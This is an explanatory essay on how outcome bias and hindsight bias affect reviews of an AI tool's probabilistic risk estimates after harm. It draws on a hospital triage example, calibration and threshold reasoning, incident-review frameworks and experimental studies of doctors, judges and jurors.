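# Outcome bias when incident reviews judge an AI's probabilistic advice

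## What is being judged when harm follows an AI's estimate

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly. Psychologists have studied it mainly in judgments of medical decisions, gambles and business choices. It now matters for AI too, because many AI systems give advice as probabilities. When a system puts the chance of some harm at a few per cent and the harm then happens, a hospital panel, a regulator, a court or the developer has to decide whether the estimate was bad or the case was unlucky. The harm alone is not enough to decide this, since an event with a 3% chance happens about 3 times in 100.

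Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to estimate each emergency patient's chance of serious deterioration within 48 hours, and admits anyone at 5% or more. The tool estimates 3% for one patient. A doctor sends the patient home, where the patient deteriorates and suffers a permanent injury. Each year, about 10,000 patients at this hospital get an estimate near 3%. If those estimates are right, the hospital should expect about 300 of them, or almost six a week, to deteriorate after being sent home, though not all of them will suffer lasting harm.

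Hospitals already use tools much like this one, mostly for patients already on the wards. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of an AI alert system that called the rapid response team automatically. Fewer inpatients died when it was in use.

### The estimate, the display, the threshold and the action

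Someone who asks whether "the AI got it wrong" could be asking about the 3% estimate, how the screen presented it, the 5% threshold at which the hospital admits patients, or the decision to send the patient home. Different people are usually responsible for these. The developer produced the estimate, hospital managers probably chose the threshold, and a doctor discharged the patient.

The test of an estimate is how often the event happens among people who get the same number. Statisticians call the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies calibration. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give the example that if a well-calibrated tool gives a group of patients an estimate of 10%, about ten in every hundred of them have the condition or go on to develop it. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), the philosopher Lily Hu states this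 formally as P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r) = r for every score r, where s(X) is the score of person X and Y equals 1 if the event occurs. At the hospital, calibration at 3% means that roughly 300 of the 10,000 patients deteriorate.

Suppose the true count is 800. The estimate is then badly wrong, and the whole group belongs above the admission threshold, even though the screen displayed the estimate correctly, the threshold was sensible and the doctor followed the rule. This can happen without a programming error. Van Calster and colleagues point out that disease rates and patient mix vary between hospitals and change over time. An algorithm developed where a condition is common tends to overestimate risk where it is rarer, and vice versa.

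Now suppose the 3% is right but the doctor never sees it, because the screen shows a green "low risk" label for everything under 5%. A patient at 4.9% and a patient at 0.1% then look identical, although the first is about fifty times as likely to deteriorate. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) describes the same loss of information in cancer diagnosis, where a woman with a 30% risk of malignancy can be labelled "low-risk" because 30% falls below the threshold. A doctor who sees "low risk" has less reason than one who sees "3%" to tell the patient which symptoms should bring them straight back. But Wynants and colleagues accept that risk groups help where staff must act at once, as in emergency medicine.

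The threshold depends on values as well as on data. Wynants and colleagues derive it from two quantities: C, the harm of intervening when there was no need, and B, the benefit of intervening when there was. For a calibrated model whose use costs nothing in patients who are correctly left alone, the threshold that minimises expected harm is

t = C / (C + B).

For a model of ovarian cancer, they put C at 5 and B at 80 percentage points of death or severe illness, which gives a threshold of 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. A 5% threshold implies that B is 19 times C. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same ratio in patients, with a 5% threshold meaning that up to 19 false positives are acceptable for each true positive.

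The hospital's managers have therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a needed admission does 19 times as much good as an unneeded one does harm. A critic might say that permanent injury is grave enough to make the ratio 40. The threshold would then be 1/41, about 2.4%, and the hospital should have admitted this patient on the same estimate. That would be a fault in the hospital's policy, and a reviewer could not use it to judge the AI's accuracy. Thresholds are often poorly justified in practice. Wynants and colleagues complain that researchers tend to set them ad hoc, for instance by maximising a statistical index on one dataset, without considering how much harm a missed case does.

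The action can be wrong even when everything before it was sound. For example, a nurse might notice after the tool has run that the patient has become confused, and the doctor might discharge the patient anyway because the estimate was under 5%. If the tool was underestimating risk across the whole group and the doctor had no way of knowing, the discharge may have been reasonable despite the faulty estimate. A doctor who sends home a patient at 7%, against the rule and for no good reason, has acted badly even if the patient comes to no harm, though few hospitals would convene a panel to review that decision.

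### A decision as a bet

People who study decisions have long held this standard. Baron and Hershey (1988) open *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* with several statements of it. In one, the decision theorist Ward Edwards argued that because people decide under uncertainty, a decision is a bet, and its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

In the hospital case, the estimated chance of deterioration is 3%. The stakes are the harm of deteriorating at home, weighed against the harm of unneeded admission and monitoring. Admitting all 10,000 patients with an estimate near 3% would have meant about 32 unnecessary admissions for each necessary one, well above the 19 the hospital had decided to tolerate. This calculation is the same whether or not this patient recovered. A reviewer can challenge the decision not to admit by disputing the 3% estimate or the limit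 of 19. Adding the injury to the calculation would count it twice, because the stakes already include it.

Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows (typically the outcome), and what both knew. They allow that when a judge cannot tell what the decision maker knew and has nothing else to go on, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision from a bad outcome. A logged AI estimate removes part of that ignorance, because reviewers can look up the number the doctor saw instead of guessing it from the injury. They may still doubt that the number was well founded, and a single outcome provides some evidence about that, though usually not much.

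### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People often confuse outcome bias with hindsight bias, which is the belief after an event that it was more likely or more foreseeable than it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a voter who in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the presidency, and who after the election is sure that the chance in August was 80% or more.

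They describe two ways of measuring the effect. In one, researchers ask people for a probability before the event and later ask them to recall it, which reveals distorted memory. In the other, people who know the outcome try to answer as if they did not, and comparing their answers with those of a group that was not told reveals distorted reconstruction. Both distortions could occur at the hospital. The doctor may sincerely remember having been more uneasy about this patient than a 3% risk would warrant. A panel member who was not there may read the notes and conclude that any competent clinician would have put the risk at 15%. The log preserves the 3% estimate, but people may misremember what they thought of it at the time.

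Hindsight bias changes the judged probability, while outcome bias can change the rating of the decision even when that probability stays the same. A panel member shows outcome bias alone if they accept that the risk was 3% but rate this discharge as poor, when they would have rated it acceptable had the patient recovered. Baron and Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling their subjects the probabilities, and found it in five experiments. Outside the laboratory the two biases can add up, because knowing the outcome makes the decision look worse both directly and by raising the judged probability. Showing a panel the correct ex ante probability (the probability as things stood before the event) addresses hindsight bias but may leave outcome bias untouched.

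This error is easy to make, as an example from research on trust in automation shows. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) imagine two medically identical patients, Mark and Brian, whom a clinical system places at very low risk of colon cancer. Mark insists on a colonoscopy, and doctors find and remove cancerous polyps. Brian does not have one and later learns that he has cancer. Yang and colleagues ask whether trust in the system should fall equally in both cases, since the advice was the same. They also assume that the system was wrong about both men. It was wrong if its output was "no cancer", but if its output was a low probability, two bad cases do not show that the estimate was wrong. Judging the estimate would require knowing how many other people received the same advice and stayed well.

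### Which past cases and which facts count

To say that 3% was too low, a reviewer needs something to compare it with. This is usually the base rate, meaning how often the harm occurred in a reference class, or set of similar past cases. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes estimating the chance that a woman called Alice will die within 12 months by picking a suitable class to which she belongs, counting the deaths in it, and reporting the proportion. But Alice belongs to many classes at once. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) makes the same point about a man called Sam, whose "risk" depends on which of his characteristics one counts.

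The hospital's patient belongs to several groups at once, including people with a score near 3%, people of the same age, and people who came in with the same complaint. The base rate might be 3% in one of these groups and 6% in another, on opposite sides of the threshold. This is a serious difficulty for any review, and Hu shows why no amount of calibration removes it. For any imperfect predictor, somebody can define a group consisting only of the people it got wrong, and its scores are not calibrated within that group. A reviewer who knows how the case ended can easily define such a group by accident, adding details from the patient's notes until the 3% looks absurd.

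One protection is to judge the estimate without using anything learned after the AI gave it. Roese and Vohs illustrate the need for this with a malpractice suit in which a second physician, who has seen an obvious tumour on a later X-ray, testifies that the first physician should have spotted it on an earlier film that looks normal to the naked eye. They note that the law in many countries already holds defendants responsible only for what they could reasonably have known at the time.

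The cut-off does not excuse a failure to use information that was already available. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which an algorithm marks a young man as healthy from his blood results, and he dies of cardiac arrest six weeks later. The algorithm had not taken account of his family history, which included many early cardiac deaths. That history was available before the advice was given, so a reviewer may fairly ask why the algorithm did not use it. But the same gap affected every patient the algorithm assessed, including those who went home and stayed well. Baron and Hershey observe that the argument for gathering more information is equally true after a good outcome, though a bad outcome makes it more noticeable.

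### Who holds the review, and for what purpose

A review meant for learning can use the outcome freely, as long as it focuses on future decisions. Roese and Vohs argue that hindsight is useful when people apply it to present and future choices, but misleading when they use it to grade someone who lacked it. After this injury, the hospital may decide to add a variable to the tool or telephone discharged patients the next morning, without implying that the original 3% estimate was made carelessly.

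NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* limits hospital panels' reviews to learning and excludes any attempt to apportion blame or to determine culpability, preventability or cause of death. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) offers methods including the after action review, in which staff ask what they expected to happen, what did happen, what the difference was and what they can learn. These questions are hard to apply to a probabilistic estimate, because anyone who understood the 3% expected some such patients to deteriorate. One deterioration therefore does not differ from what they expected, though six hundred in a year would.

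NHS England wants disciplinary and criminal inquiries kept entirely apart from the learning review. It leaves fitness to practise to employers and professional regulators, and possible crimes to the police. If the patient had died, a coroner might also have investigated. Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises hospitals, warns in its *NHS Futures newsletter on PSIRF* of friction between coroners' investigations and learning reviews, because coroners must answer questions set by statute that the reviews deliberately avoid.

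When an injured patient claims compensation, the issue is who will pay, and the size of the harm matters in a way it doesn't when grading the decision. Baron and Hershey accept that heavier penalties for worse consequences can make sense, partly because it is hard to find out what a person knew and partly because a simple rule sets a clearer precedent. They therefore asked their subjects about the quality of the thinking and avoided the word "responsibility". The rules on who pays are still unsettled for medical AI. According to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, between 77% and 88% of respondents to a British national commission said the current legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps.

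Safety bodies and developers mostly want to know whether the same fault could harm other patients. HIT Consultant reports that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, is opening its confidential incident channel to AI cases and will send hazard alerts to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when a flaw affects more than one site. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents, assess the risk and take corrective action, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new start dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

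Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. A developer may want to repair the tool quickly, but an update might overwrite the only version that produced the 3% estimate, which everyone else needs to examine.

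## How knowing the outcome changes reviewers' judgments

The best-known demonstration of outcome bias is Baron and Hershey's first experiment, which described a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The decision and the stated risk were the same in both versions of the case, but the operation succeeded in one and the man died in the other. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When the man lived, their average rating was 0.85, close to the 1 that meant the decision was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable. When he died, it was −0.05, close to the 0 that meant the two options were equally good.

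Each student judged both versions, spread out among 15 medical cases. This design probably shrinks the effect, since many students said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Even so, students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the matched pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no but still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had given successes higher ratings.

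The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they did not. To rule this out, the third experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take either $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, 40 subjects rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated his choice of the safe $200 higher when the gamble would have paid nothing (15.1) than when it would have paid out (9.3).

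In the fifth experiment, the outcome led people to prefer the worse decision maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 members of a class to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. The student draws from the unknown deck first and then switches to the half-red deck, after a win in one version and after a loss in another. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck is less than half red. But after the wins, 13 subjects became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

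One pair of cases in the second experiment, which had 41 subjects, is closer to the hospital's discharge decision because the physician chooses not to act on a small risk. A woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. Even a positive result would raise the chance to only about 17%, so the X-ray could not change the treatment decision. Subjects rated the physician who skipped it at −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. But when Baron and Hershey repeated this pair with 29 students in their fourth experiment, the two ratings were nearly equal (−10.5 and −11.0).

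Raters in both experiments did disapprove of skipping the test. Physicians who ordered the useless X-ray, got a negative result and did not treat received average ratings between 11 and 19, whether or not the woman had cancer. A panel reviewing a discharge may therefore be harsh partly because the doctor did nothing, independently of the injury.

### Larger samples

An experiment with 20 students is too small to measure an effect precisely. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people recruited online. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. Each participant saw only one ending, as a real reviewer would. When the physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. When the patient had made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

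Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Here d was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, both large by the standards of psychology. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with those from the original study, because they changed the design and used only one of its scenarios.

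Their participants also disagreed with the Pennsylvania students about whether reviewers should consider the outcome. Only 44 of 705 said that a reviewer should probably or definitely leave it out, and even these 44 rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). The rest may have been applying a standard they sincerely held. So a hospital cannot assume that panel members who are influenced by the outcome believe they should ignore it.

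*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the surgery question in a larger survey of 2,058 Americans, designed mainly to collect data for simulating individual people with language models. Those told that the surgery succeeded rated the physician's decision 1.66 on average, and those told that it failed rated it 0.88. When the same people answered again a few weeks later, with the same ending as before, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. This shows that the gap is fairly stable, but the second round is not another independent replication because the same people answered.

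The comparison is also flawed because the two groups rated different decisions. People who read about the successful operation saw a death risk of 8%, while those who read about the failed one saw a risk of 2%. People rated the safer operation lower, which probably makes the result more striking, but the gap of 0.78 does not measure outcome bias alone. Toubia and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer as each participant would. The simulated participants showed no significant difference between the two endings. That is weak evidence of fairness, because they all approved of the decision, and an unbiased judge would have had some reason to prefer the safer operation.

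### Doctors reviewing other doctors

Members of the public may not judge a medical decision as a clinical panel would. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, tested 62 Dutch doctors who had supervised general practice trainees for about eight years on average. Each supervisor read six invented cases in which a trainee chose between two plausible diagnoses. Three cases ended well and three badly, and the researchers varied which ones. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers on antibiotics or deteriorates because of an undiagnosed clot.

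The supervisors gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones. Six is the pass mark in Dutch education, so on average the same reasoning passed or failed depending on how the patient fared. The trainee overlooked something in both versions, and 5.25 may well be the fairer mark, but in that case the supervisors were too lenient when the patient recovered.

This would have been hard to detect from the supervisors' written comments. About 97% of their points concerned the diagnostic process, and they wrote 31% more criticisms after bad outcomes. Scoring the trainee again after writing the comments made no difference to the marks. An injury can therefore account for much of a panel report's severity even when the report discusses only the reasoning and never mentions the injury as a ground for criticism.

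Van Sassen and colleagues had no group that read the cases without an ending, so they could not tell whether bad outcomes lowered the marks or good ones raised them. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) included such a group in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*. They sent four emergency cases to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, and randomly varied whether each case had a good ending, a bad one or none. The doctors judged whether the care was adequate and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. The table gives the results for three of the cases.

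| Case | Ending shown | Doctors rating care adequate | Average estimated chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Bad | 44% | 32.4% |
| | None | 84% | 14.9% |
| | Good | 88% | 20.0% |
| Trauma | Bad | 9% | 43.5% |
| | None | 31% | 32.1% |
| | Good | 43% | 31.5% |
| Chest pain | Bad | 5% | 62.2% |
| | None | 8% | 49.2% |
| | Good | 24% | 38.2% |

In the abdominal pain case, where the care was fairly good, a bad outcome almost halved the share of doctors who called it adequate, while a good outcome hardly changed it. The pattern appears to reverse in the chest pain case, where the care was poor. Few doctors approved of the care without knowing the outcome, a bad outcome made little difference, and a good outcome seems to have led some to approve. If this pattern is general, reviewers who hear only about injuries will judge decent care too harshly, and nobody will notice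 poor care that did no harm.

Knowing the outcome also raised doctors' probability estimates. Doctors who knew that the patient with abdominal pain had done badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 32.4%, more than double the estimate from doctors who weren't told the outcome. Plaum and colleagues found this hindsight bias alongside harsher ratings in all three cases. Because they did not state the true probabilities, their results cannot show how much of the harshness came from the inflated estimates.

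The fourth case, a patient with a headache who received excellent care, showed neither effect. Whatever the ending, the doctors gave similar ratings and put the chance of a bad outcome between 6.6% and 8.0%. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors all recognised the bad outcome as rare. This is somewhat encouraging for the hospital case, where a 3% estimate is on file, although reviewers may trust an AI's estimate less than doctors trust their own sense that something is rare.

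The severity of the harm may also matter. Van Sassen and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Caplan in which reviewers judged care inadequate more often when the patient's injury was permanent than when it was temporary. The hospital's patient has a permanent injury, so this effect is likely to be strong for its panel.

In a smaller study, *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave focus groups of doctors in England and Wales a psychiatric case from a published NHS homicide investigation. Halfway through the discussion, the researchers told each group that the patient had died by suicide, had killed someone else, or had neither suffered nor caused harm. The doctors did not change the treatment plan they preferred. But those who heard of a homicide began to stress passages about risk to others that they had previously passed over,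 and those who heard that nothing had happened viewed the original plan much more favourably. These are preliminary results from a sample of ten, published as a conference abstract. The doctors may also have kept to their plans because they had already stated them in front of colleagues.

### Negligence and the drawbridge

Negligence cases usually turn on whether someone should have taken a precaution. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked 76 Stanford students to judge this for an imaginary accident, some from the point of view of people before it happened and others from after. The students listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city has no need to raise the bridge in winter, when the river is usually frozen, but ice or a loose boat could get trapped beneath it and cause a flood. An operator could prevent this by raising the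 bridge.

One group of 25 students heard the evidence as a planning hearing. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the students had to recommend hiring the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. This cut-off comes from the Hand formula, a cost-benefit test for negligence in American law. Witnesses said the river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. A retired dock inspector recalled boats breaking loose four or five times in 40 years. Six students (24%) wanted to hire the operator.

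A second group of 26 students heard nearly the same testimony, presented as a trial. The city had decided against an operator, a barge had lodged under the bridge in the first winter, and the flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told the students to find the city responsible if the chance of a flood had been above 10%, based only on what the city could have known when it decided. Fifteen of the 26 (58%) found the city responsible, although three quarters of the first group had made the same choice as the city.

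A third group of 25 heard the same trial with an added warning. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. The defence lawyer also invited them to imagine that no flood had happened. Fourteen of the 25 (56%) still found the city responsible. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that some students may have missed the warning or not acted on it, since they did not have to write the alternatives down.

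The groups were small, so the percentages are rough. A simple calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 59 percentage points for the gap between the first two groups. The comparison between the two trial groups is just as imprecise, so the experiment might have missed a moderate benefit from the warning. The result is a good reason not to rely on a warning alone, but it does not prove that warnings are useless.

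The students' probability estimates also make the result harder to interpret. The trial groups gave higher estimates overall, but students who made the same decision gave similar estimates before and after the flood. Among those who favoured the operator or blamed the city, the average was 15.9% before and 17.8% after. Among the rest, it was 7.0% before and 6.5% after. Perhaps the students first decided which side of 10% the risk fell on and then picked a number to match. Some may have decided on blame first. A reviewer at the hospital could do the same with the 5% admission threshold, deciding that the discharge was wrong and then concluding that the true risk must have been 7% or 8%.

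The experiment also doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred. A flood in the bridge's first winter is also some evidence that floods are common there, so a student who raised the estimate was not necessarily reasoning badly. Raising it was still a legal mistake, because the judge had told the students to use only what the city could have known beforehand.

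### Professional judges

*What Juries Can't Do Well* (Hastie and Viscusi, 1998) compared 95 American state judges with 277 members of the public. Participants considered the case of a railroad that regulators had ordered to stop running trains until it improved a stretch of track. Some judged the case before any accident and decided whether to uphold the order. Others learned that the railroad had lawfully kept running trains and that an accident had polluted a river. They decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages, which are added to the victims' compensation to punish reckless conduct.

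Among the public, the share deciding against the railroad rose from 33% before the accident to 67% after it. Among the judges, it rose from 15% to 25%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Hastie and Viscusi think a larger sample of judges would have shown a real but smaller effect than among the public.

The judges' probability estimates did show hindsight bias. Those who knew about the accident put its probability almost twice as high as those who did not, a significant difference. They seem to have kept this bias out of their verdicts by applying a demanding legal standard for recklessness, one that required far more than a failed cost-benefit test. Improving the track would have cost $2.3 million and the accident caused $24 million of damage, so a risk of about 10% was enough to justify the work. Yet among the judges who knew of the accident, none of the half with the lower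 estimates ruled against the railroad, even though estimates in that half went up to about 35%.

This comparison has weaknesses. Upholding a safety order and awarding punitive damages are different decisions, so the accident was not the only difference between them. The oil company Exxon also helped fund the research, which argues that juries are badly equipped to manage risk through punitive damages.

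Judges may be less protected from hindsight bias when the legal question is foreseeability itself. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan in which 84 German judges read a criminal case with or without its outcome. Those who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and, largely for that reason, more often found negligence. The judges were young, about 31 on average, and had one to eight years of trial experience. Oeberst and Goeckenjan describe the evidence on judges as sparse and mixed. That evidence fits the idea that legal training does little to keep hindsight from affecting a judge's estimate of the risk, though a strict legal test can sometimes keep it from affecting the verdict.

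### Why knowing the outcome has this effect

One explanation of hindsight bias is that people want to understand why things happen. Once they know the outcome, they look for facts that explain it and give little weight to those that pointed the other way. At the hospital, a panel might seize on a slightly fast pulse in the patient's notes and pass over a normal temperature and blood pressure. The doctors who returned to the passages about violence after hearing of a homicide did much the same.

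According to Palo Alto University's summary, hindsight bias comes from effortful reasoning and does not appear when people lack the mental capacity to work out an explanation. If this is right, giving a review panel more time and more information about the case could increase the bias, unless its members also look for reasons why the patient might have stayed well.

Another explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from a salient value and adjust too little. Someone trying to reconstruct how things looked beforehand starts from the known result and does not adjust enough. Kamin and Rachlinski describe hindsight this way. The two explanations are compatible, since a good causal story would make it harder to adjust away from the known result.

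Outcome bias needs a further explanation, because it appears even when everyone accepts the stated probability. Baron and Hershey proposed that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision. They tested this by asking subjects how important various considerations were. Subjects gave relatively more weight to the reasons against operating after a death if the physician had made the decision, but they did not reliably do so if the patient had made it. Attention therefore explains at most part of outcome bias.

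They also suspected that people keep judging decisions by their results out of habit, even when they know the odds. A few subjects openly defended doing this, and one argued that a good outcome shows a physician to be lucky with decisions. Aiyer and colleagues found that people who heard about a success were more inclined to think that most others would have made the same choice, which may also contribute to the effect. They estimate that this accounts for about 15% of it, but they had not planned the analysis in advance and call the result preliminary.

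### How large and how general the effects are

Averaged over many studies, hindsight bias is smaller than the most striking experiments suggest. *The Hindsight Bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and people's judgments, equivalent to a standardized difference (d) of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found a d of 0.39 across 95 studies, which means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who do not. These averages cover only hindsight bias, so they cannot predict how far an injury will lower a reviewer's rating of a decision.

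The effect also varies a good deal around the average and can even reverse. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning how they had turned out, but their memories of their expectations shifted towards the actual result. A reviewer could therefore be right to say "I never saw this coming" and still misremember the estimate they gave at the time.

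Almost all of this evidence comes from short written cases that people judged alone, with nothing at stake. A real panel can question the doctor, debate the case for weeks and bring in specialists. These steps might correct the bias, or they might give the members more material for a convincing story. Kamin and Rachlinski noted that the effect of group discussion on hindsight bias was unknown when they wrote. Real reviewers may also have met the injured patient, while participants in these experiments only read a sentence about the patient.

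## How people judge an adviser whose low estimate was followed by harm

The experiments on outcome bias mostly asked people to rate a decision, but an AI that puts a patient's risk at 3% has made a forecast. A panel reviewing that forecast will want to know whether to trust the tool again. People tend to lose trust in a forecaster when something they were told was unlikely happens, and how much they lose depends partly on how the forecaster expressed the probability.

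### Words and numbers

People typically take "unlikely" to mean a chance of about 20%. In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018) compared people's ratings of a forecaster's credibility before and after an "unlikely" event occurred. Forecasters had used a word, a single number, a range of numbers, or a mixture of words and numbers.

Forecasters lost the least credibility when they had used numbers, though the format had made no significant difference before the event. A range of 10% to 30% protected credibility about as well as a single figure of 20%, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come just from an exact figure making a forecaster look more expert.

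In these experiments, every event that the forecaster called improbable happened. The experiments therefore could not show whether people prefer numbers in general or only after a surprise.

### Which way a phrase points

"Unlikely" and "a 20% chance" can express the same probability but draw attention to different outcomes. You might lay an extra place for a friend who says there is "some chance" of coming to dinner, but probably not for one who says it is "doubtful", although both phrases suggest a low probability. Psychologists call this property directionality. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, whereas "a 20% chance" draws attention, if anything, to the event happening. If the event then happens, it goes against the direction of "unlikely" but not clearly against that of "a 20% chance".

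In *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, Jenkins and Harris (2020) tested this explanation in two experiments, the first with outcomes that had been forecast as improbable and the second with outcomes that had been forecast as probable. In both, people found forecasters less credible and less correct when their phrasing had pointed toward the wrong outcome. A forecaster could therefore lose credibility even when the more probable outcome had occurred.

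Two experiments, with 258 and 601 adults in Canada and the United States, separated the effect of directionality from a general preference for numbers. Participants imagined consulting a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser said that a substantial rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or put the chance at about 20% or 70% (25% or 75% in the second experiment). Participants read that they had acted on the forecast, by investing or staying out, and then learned how the stock had performed. They rated how accurate the forecast was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

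When advisers gave a low probability that a stock would rise and it rose anyway, participants found those who had used a number much more credible than those who had said "unlikely" (d = 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second). When the stock did not rise, participants found the advisers who had said "unlikely" more credible (d = 0.80 and 0.46). The format made no difference for high forecasts, where the word and the number both point towards a rise. A general preference for numbers cannot explain why participants favoured the word when the low forecast was followed by no rise.

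The second experiment asked participants what percentage they took "unlikely" to mean, to test whether they read it as well below 25%, which would have made the rise a bigger miss. Their answers averaged 48% but varied widely. By that average, the adviser who said "unlikely" had given the rise almost an even chance and should have lost less credibility than the one who said 25%, but lost more.

Participants seem to have judged a recommendation that the adviser never made. They thought "unlikely" was a clearer recommendation against investing than "25%", but a less clear statement of the probability. An adviser's credibility depended heavily on whether the implied recommendation had turned out well. The researchers proposed that experts who inform other people's decisions, such as intelligence analysts, should give probabilities as numbers. If a decision maker also wants a recommendation,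 the expert should state it separately and give reasons.

The same proposal would suit the hospital's screen. A green "low risk" label sounds like advice to send the patient home, so after an injury it looks like bad advice. The screen could instead show "3% chance of deterioration" and "hospital policy: admit at 5% or above" on separate lines. A panel could then see that the tool supplied the first line and the managers the second. Directionality may matter even when both forecasts are numerical. "A 97% chance of staying well" is the same forecast as "a 3% chance of deterioration", but it emphasizes the outcome that didn't happen, so it might reduce trust in the tool more after an injury. The stock experiments did not compare such phrasings.

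Giving risks as numbers would protect a bad forecaster too. If 8% of patients given a 3% risk deteriorated, the tool would probably keep as much trust after one injury as an accurate tool would. A developer might therefore prefer numbers for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Still, numbers make accuracy easier to check, because an auditor can compare 3% with the share of patients who deteriorated more easily than they can compare "low risk" with it.

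### Jurors and a radiologist's AI

Researchers studying medical AI have mostly asked how people judge the doctor who used it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which 1,334 American adults acted as jurors. They considered a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed in a stroke patient or a cancer in a patient who later died. The researchers randomly varied what the jurors read about an AI that had examined the same images. The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

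| What jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, with its error rate | 34% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, with its error rate | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake, with the same consequences, in every version. The share of people who sided with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points when an AI had caught the bleed, and fell by only about 6 points when the AI had missed it.

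The two error rates in the table measure different things. The false omission rate applies when the AI finds nothing, and the false discovery rate applies when it raises an alarm:

false omission rate = abnormal scans marked clear / all scans marked clear

false discovery rate = normal scans flagged / all scans flagged

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a bleed. It flags 90 of the bleeds, along with 90 healthy scans. Of the 820 scans it marks clear, 10 contain a bleed, so the false omission rate is about 1.2%. Of the 180 it flags, 90 are healthy, so the false discovery rate is 50%. A juror who knows only that this AI catches nine bleeds in ten may think it reckless to overrule a flag, even though a radiologist who trusted every flag would be wrong on half of the flagged scans.

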